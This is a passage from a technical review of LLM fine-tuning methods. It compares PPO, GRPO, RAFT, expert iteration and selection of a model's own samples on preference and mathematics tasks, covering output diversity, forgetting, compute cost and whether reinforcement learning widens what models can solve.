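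One of their variants isolates the value of the discarded responses better than the hybrid does. It used DPO to train on one pair per prompt, the best and worst of the 16 responses. On Anthropic's prompts it won 72.5% of comparisons, 12 points more than fine-tuning on the best response alone, although both methods had the same samples and scores. Learning to avoid the worst response seems to have helped a lot there, though DPO, unlike plain fine-tuning, also regularizes toward the reference model. On WebGPT's questions, with the narrower reward model, the gain was only 1 point.

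### Why the studies disagree

The three studies gave PPO very different conditions.

| | *AlpacaFarm* | Hu and colleagues | Khaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses available for selection | 16 per prompt from the model | Existing datasets | 16 per prompt from the model |
| PPO learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵, with LoRA |
| PPO responses per step | 512 | 1,024 | 64 |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 (human feedback) | 0.01 | 0.2 |
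| Responses PPO generated | 20,000–41,000 at its peak | About 100,000 | 10,000–13,000 |
| Judges | Crowdworkers and models | Researchers and GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

PPO had the least favourable conditions in *RS-DPO*. To fit PPO into the memory of eight GPUs, Khaki and colleagues stored the policy and reward model in an 8-bit format and trained only small LoRA matrices. PPO trained on about one response per prompt, while the selection methods could choose among 16. PPO's KL coefficient was ten times the one *AlpacaFarm* used with human feedback, although the reward models' scales may differ. The study shows that the hybrid is a good choice on limited hardware, but not that it would beat a PPO run given more memory and tuning.

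Reward model quality also mattered. On the WebGPT questions, PPO fell by 4.7 points with the narrower reward model, while plain selection fell by 2.8 and the hybrid by 2.6. Khaki and colleagues conclude that PPO is more sensitive to the reward model. That is plausible, since PPO keeps searching for responses the reward model scores highly, but the differences between these drops are smaller than the margin of error.

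Across all three studies, PPO usually beat plain selection when the team had tuned PPO, and lost its advantage when the team could do little tuning. None of the studies compared PPO with a selection method that ran for many rounds and was tuned equally. Ahmadian and colleagues came closer by testing RAFT, a repeated selection method, which beat ordinary PPO but lost to RLOO.

### Diversity

Win rates don't measure how varied a model's answers are or how well it handles unfamiliar prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied both for summarisation and instruction following in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Models trained with PPO generalised better than supervised ones, especially to prompts that differed more from the training data, but their responses were much less varied. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists narrow output distributions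 as a limitation of RLHF, and adds that training can make a model's probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence.

These results compare RLHF with supervised training on reference answers, so they don't show whether PPO reduces the diversity of a model's answers more than fine-tuning on the model's own best samples does. That method also favours whatever the reward model scores highly. A direct test would train one model with each method to the same reward, then count the distinct answers each gives to the same prompt. Research on the loss of diversity has since moved towards training with verifiers, the subject of *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026).

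### Forgetting

Selecting from a model's own samples doesn't prevent forgetting. The main experiments in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* used rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a 3B model. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and was then trained on the best response to each prompt. Over ten rounds, the reward rose while reading comprehension and translation steadily declined. Scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell.

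Raising PPO's KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it. Weight averaging, the paper's best remedy, did better than the KL penalty. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of the three groups of tasks, even when there was four times as much of that text as RLHF data. The experiments compare remedies within each method, so they don't show whether PPO or selection causes more forgetting.

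*RL's Razor* seems to suggest the opposite, since it credits training on a model's own samples with protecting earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, comparing GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on answers that did not come from the model. They ran each method with dozens of settings so that they could compare models that were equally good at the new task. Even without a KL penalty, GRPO left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most of all after training on mathematics.

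They found that forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the original on the new task, measured by KL divergence averaged over the original model's responses rather than the trained model's. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers used the correct labels they had calculated would move the model least.

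This helps to reconcile the two papers. Training on a model's own samples keeps each update small, but many updates can still add up to a large change. If each round reproduced best-of-32 exactly, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-32¹⁰, with a KL divergence of up to 34 nats from the starting model. Real fine-tuning is less exact, but a method that repeatedly optimizes a learned reward can move the model much further than one that stops once the answers are correct.

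In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues tested an objective that gave wrong answers no weight, which is close to selection with constant resampling. Like GRPO, it reached high accuracy while staying close to the original model. A concurrent study by Lai and colleagues (2025) instead credited reinforcement learning's advantage to negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only success or failure on the task, so their result needs testing with PPO and a learned reward.

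### Cost in training and at use

The studies' results differ even more on compute than on quality. Hu and colleagues report 730 GPU-hours for PPO, 65 for conditional alignment and 27.5 for filtering. In *AlpacaFarm*, PPO reached its best checkpoint in under two hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or less than 16 GPU-hours. Expert iteration took about four hours to generate its samples and up to another hour to train on them, so it used more compute than PPO.

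The main reason is the number of responses each method had to generate. Hu and colleagues' offline methods reused existing responses, while their PPO run generated 100,000 new ones. In *AlpacaFarm*, expert iteration generated about 8 to 16 times as many responses as PPO had generated by its best checkpoints. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their PPO system was also inefficient, because it spread four models across 12 machines, some of which sat idle while others worked. Fine-tuning on selected samples takes little compute only if the samples already exist or the developer can use them many times, as Meta did by training several model sizes on one set.

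With enough queries, training a policy takes less total time than best-of-*n*, and *AlpacaFarm*'s timings allow a rough estimate of how many. Generating 320,000 responses took four hours, or 80,000 an hour, so a two-hour PPO run takes as long as generating 160,000 responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 more responses per query than a trained policy does, so PPO takes less total time after about 11,000 queries. For expert iteration, which takes five hours to train, the figure is about 27,000. These estimates ignore the trained models' longer answers and the time spent training the reward model, which all three methods need.

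Tuning greatly increases the number of queries PPO needs to break even. A full PPO run of 390 steps would take nearly ten hours at the same speed, and ten such runs to tune the KL coefficient would use as much compute as generating 8 million responses. PPO would then need more than 500,000 queries before it used less total compute than best-of-16. A popular assistant would pass that number quickly, but a research project that needs a few thousand good answers would do better to sample 16 responses to each prompt and keep the best.

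## Training only on correct answers in mathematics, compared with PPO

The preference studies did not settle how PPO compares with an equally tuned selection method that keeps drawing fresh samples. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested this on mathematics problems. A verifier supplied the reward, so there was no reward model to exploit. The experiment therefore isolates the learning rule, but it can't show which method works better with a flawed reward.

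### Design and results

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without instruction tuning, and LLaMA-3.2-3B, a smaller, instruction-tuned general model. The problems came from a set of about 860,000, ranging from Chinese school exercises to international olympiads. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts, and RAFT and GRPO sampled four responses of up to 4,096 tokens for each prompt. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. RAFT discarded the wrong answers and fine-tuned the current policy on the correct ones.

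The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench), with 16 responses to each problem. REINFORCE here uses the raw reward with no baseline.

| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen 7B (%) | LLaMA 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
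| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT came close to PPO on both models, although it discarded every wrong answer and used no value model. RAFT++, an improved version, beat PPO on both.

### Adding PPO's clip to selection

RAFT makes more than one update on each batch, so its later updates train on samples from a slightly older policy. PPO has the same problem, and RAFT++ borrows PPO's solution. It maximises

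$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\big)$$

where *D* is the set of right answers, |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response and ρₜ is PPO's probability ratio. This is PPO's clipped objective with an advantage of 1 for every token of a right answer, so only the upper limit has any effect.

Using the ratio without the clip did worse than plain RAFT, perhaps because it gives the most weight to tokens whose probability has already risen most. Plain RAFT gives every token's gradient a weight of 1, however far the token's probability has moved. With the unclipped ratio, the weight equals ρₜ, so a token whose ratio has reached 1.5 gets a weight of 1.5. The clip would reduce that weight to 0.

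Ahmadian and colleagues had earlier removed PPO's clipping without harm in experiments with short responses. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping may matter even if it is rare, because it acts when a probability ratio is far from 1 and a single update could do a lot of damage.

### A fast start and falling entropy

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the policy's entropy (the spread of its next-token probabilities) fell much faster under RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of exploration, since a policy that writes nearly the same solution every time has few new solutions to learn from.

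The average update can't explain the difference, because at the first step it has the same direction whether wrong answers get a weight of 0 or −1. But the updates from individual batches differ. Suppose a model always solves a problem, by either of two equally likely routes, and a batch of four responses contains three solutions by the first route and one by the second. RAFT++ reinforces all four, so the first route becomes more likely and will probably fill more of the next batch. Over many batches, chance alone can push the policy towards a single route. GRPO gives all four responses zero weight because all are correct, so this batch doesn't change the balance between the routes.

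Raising the clip's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the LLaMA model's entropy steadier, and RAFT++ then did better in the later part of training. The limit mostly restrains rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. A higher limit therefore lets rare tokens become more likely faster.

### Prompts with no right answer

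GRPO beat plain REINFORCE by 2.4 points on the Qwen model and 4.2 on the LLaMA model, though both use wrong answers. They differ in the weights they give to a group of four responses:

| Right answers in the group | REINFORCE: right, wrong | GRPO: right, wrong | RAFT: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | –, −1 | –, 0 | –, 0 |
| 1 | +1, −1 | +1.73, −0.58 | +1, 0 |
| 2 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, 0 |
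| 3 | +1, −1 | +0.58, −1.73 | +1, 0 |
| 4 | +1, – | 0, – | +1, – |

Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE one step at a time on the LLaMA model to find out which difference mattered. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong raised the reward most. Dropping prompts whose answers were all right did little by itself, but dropping both kinds gave a slightly higher reward and steadier entropy. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's gain over REINFORCE comes mainly from ignoring prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong.

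Such prompts are common for a weak model. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, 66% of groups of four responses contain no right answer. For those groups, REINFORCE makes all four responses less likely at full weight.

One variant, which subtracted the group's mean reward, doesn't fit this explanation. It also gives an all-wrong group zero weight, because every reward in that group equals the mean. If ignoring those groups were all that mattered, this variant should have improved too. But its reward did not rise, and it drifted further from the original model, which Xiong and colleagues take as a sign of instability. The experiment is good evidence for dropping all-wrong prompts from REINFORCE, but it doesn't fully explain why GRPO works.

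Reinforce-Rej drops prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. It matched GRPO's accuracy while staying closer to the original model. However, it wastes samples, discarding about an eighth of the groups for a problem that the model solves half the time and two thirds for one that it solves 10% or 90% of the time.

### How firm the ranking is

Most of the gaps are small. PPO led RAFT by 0.2 points on one model and 1.0 on the other, and GRPO led RAFT++ by 0.2 and 0.8. No margins of error or repeated runs are reported, so the order within these pairs could easily change. A safer conclusion is that RAFT++, which combines selection with clipping, achieved nearly all of GRPO's improvement over the starting model, 99% for Qwen and 95% for LLaMA.

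PPO's place in the comparison is even less certain. Xiong and colleagues say they tuned the batch size, minibatch size and policy learning rate for every method, but none of these settings concerns the value model, which was the main source of trouble in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. They also specify four responses per prompt only for RAFT and GRPO, so PPO may have trained on fewer.

In a second experiment with the same Qwen model, PPO did about as well as GRPO. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight responses per prompt. PPO scored 76.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GRPO scored 76.3%. GRPO's 3.8-point lead over PPO in the first study may therefore come from that study's setup.

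The starting model's score also depends on how researchers test it. It scored 41.3% in the first experiment on Math500, which is drawn from MATH, and 63.2% in the second on MATH itself. The two teams used different sampling temperatures and prompts. Some of the apparent gain from training is probably just more consistent answering.

Both studies used small models. Their findings might not hold for solutions of tens of thousands of tokens, where assigning credit to individual steps matters more.

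### Expert iteration on Llama 2

An earlier paper, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024), also favoured selection. It compared the methods by training Llama 2 models on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school word problems. In each round, expert iteration sampled 96 solutions per question and fine-tuned the original model on the distinct correct ones. PPO sampled four solutions per question and trained low-rank matrices. The table gives accuracy with one attempt per question for the 7B and 13B models.

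| Test and starting point | Expert iteration (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after supervised fine-tuning | 48 and 53 | 44 and 51 |
| GSM8K, without it | 31 and 40 | 32 and 41 |
| SVAMP, without it | 58 and 69 | 44 and 51 |

After supervised fine-tuning, PPO reached its best accuracy with about 60,000 responses, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Even so, both took about a day, because PPO's memory requirements slowed its sampling. In GSM8K runs without supervised fine-tuning, reducing expert iteration from 96 samples per question to four brought the number of responses it needed close to PPO's and lowered its final accuracy by a few points.

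Havrilla and colleagues also tried selection inside PPO, by sampling several responses to each prompt and training on only the best few. Most settings did worse than training on all the responses. The KL penalty was essential even with a verifier, and without it the model collapsed after about a hundred updates. They suspect the penalty was necessary because the solutions have an unusual format, which mixes broken sentences with tagged calculations.

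Havrilla and colleagues noticed that PPO had beaten expert iteration in earlier studies with human preferences but not in theirs. They suggest that PPO's clip and KL penalty protect the policy from errors in a reward model, while expert iteration has no such protection. This is plausible and fits the finding that RAFT's performance drops more than RLOO's when rewards are noisy. But expert iteration has some protection when it restarts from the original model every round. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty gave no better true score than stopping early at the same divergence.

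### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues separated the contributions of right and wrong answers by training on each alone, using 7,500 MATH problems. Their right-only method uses the same per-token loss as RAFT++, and their wrong-only method makes sampled wrong answers less likely. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. One of their test sets, AIME 2025, has 30 problems.

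| Method (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

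Training only on correct answers again looked competitive with one attempt per problem. But with 256 attempts per problem on MATH, its solve rate was 5.7 percentage points below the starting model's, a loss that average accuracy doesn't show. Training only on wrong answers improved accuracy almost as much as PPO did, without lowering the solve rate at 256 attempts. It also kept entropy close to the starting model's, while training only on correct answers reduced it sharply. Entropy under PPO and GRPO fell between the two. The AIME differences are weaker evidence because each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points.

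The update at a single token helps explain the loss of variety. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy samples the first. If the answer is right, training changes the three tokens' scores in proportion to +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The score of the strongest alternative falls most, although that token may have led to an equally good solution. If the answer is wrong, the signs reverse and the strongest alternative's score rises most. Training only on wrong answers also stops changing the policy on a problem once it no longer gets that problem wrong.

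Training on wrong answers alone works only if the model's second choices are often good. Zhu and colleagues concede that they mainly tested Qwen models, which already reason well, and describe the method as refining what a model knows. After hundreds of updates, training on wrong answers alone made the model noticeably worse. A version that also trained on right answers, at a tenth of the weight, did not have this problem.

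The strength of the starting model may also explain why this result differs from Xiong and colleagues' finding that training on prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong does harm. Their ablation used the LLaMA model, which began at 13% accuracy, so its next most likely answer was usually wrong too. They also compared the variants by average reward on the training problems, which doesn't measure whether a method preserves rare solutions.

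A learned reward separates right from wrong less clearly, because the sign of a response's weight often depends on the rest of its batch. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to verifiers for this reason.

### Which wrong answers are useful

A wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning a 14B Qwen model to imitate only long solutions with incorrect final answers, taken from a public dataset associated with DeepSeek's R1. The model scored 31.67 points higher on AIME 2024 than Qwen's instruction-tuned version. It scored 5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on solutions with correct answers. Some of the gain must come from imitating a stronger model's habits, such as checking its work and trying another approach. Still, a method that lowers the probability of every token in a wrong answer would make those habits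 less likely too.

Models seem to learn more from near misses than from obvious mistakes. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions had more influence than other wrong answers. Training on right answers alone did little to make the plausible wrong answers less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning by training a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions, then using these as negative examples. This suggests that the most valuable responses that selection methods discard are the ones that nearly passed.

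### Whether training finds new solutions

The loss at 256 attempts bears on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva Math, a 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

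A model's average accuracy can rise while its coverage shrinks. Suppose it solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. In 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, but the trained model would have only a 23% chance of solving the second.

Lucky guesses could inflate the starting models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the starting model solved 25 problems with an accuracy below 5%, and for 24 of them it had at least one valid solution. The trained model also solved 25 such problems and had valid solutions to 23. Programming problems, where guessing is unlikely to pass every test, showed the same pattern.

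They also compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. All performed similarly, and the trained models solved far fewer problems in one attempt than the starting model could solve in 256. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. These results suggest that the choice among these algorithms matters less than where the training solutions come from.

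Part of the disagreement is over definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts training as expanding a model's capability only if the trained model solves a problem that the original could not solve with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would write any solution, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. The practical question is whether training makes a solution likely enough to find in a feasible number of attempts.

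*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues that the number of problems solved within 256 attempts can fall even as a model learns to solve new ones, because overtraining on easy problems may make it lose the ability to solve others. Some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt did become solvable during training. This could partly reflect chance, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time, and would solve the problem within another 256 attempts 40% of the time without any training. Stronger evidence comes from restricting updates to prompts on which none of eight responses was right. This raised the number of problems solved within 256 attempts above the starting model's on both benchmarks tested, while updates on prompts with more right answers could lower it.

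*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also changes which problems the model trains on, using a curriculum based on the limits of what the model can solve. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. Ordinary training had mixed effects and left pass@256 slightly below the starting model's on average. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites work claiming that prolonged reinforcement learning can by itself widen the range of problems a model can solve, but considers this hard to achieve without a large set of supervised examples.

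A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), proposes that the effect of training depends on task difficulty. On tasks where the starting model already succeeds fairly often, training mostly makes it more reliable, but on tasks near the limit of its ability, training may produce new behaviour. That would explain why the choice of prompts changes the result so much.

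The two effects may also come one after the other. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. They report that the range of problems the model could solve grew early on, and that the model then went through a long phase of becoming more reliable within that range. The first stage of training used GRPO's advantages but replaced PPO's clip with a cap on the probability ratio that lets every token contribute to the update. They made this change because a pretrained model gives useful reasoning steps very low probability.

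That first stage left the model with long, repetitive solutions and a growing mismatch between its sampling and training software. Tang and colleagues fixed both by sampling several solutions to each problem, keeping the shortest correct one, having the model cut redundant passages, and fine-tuning the original pretrained model on the result. They then resumed reinforcement learning from this model without a KL penalty.
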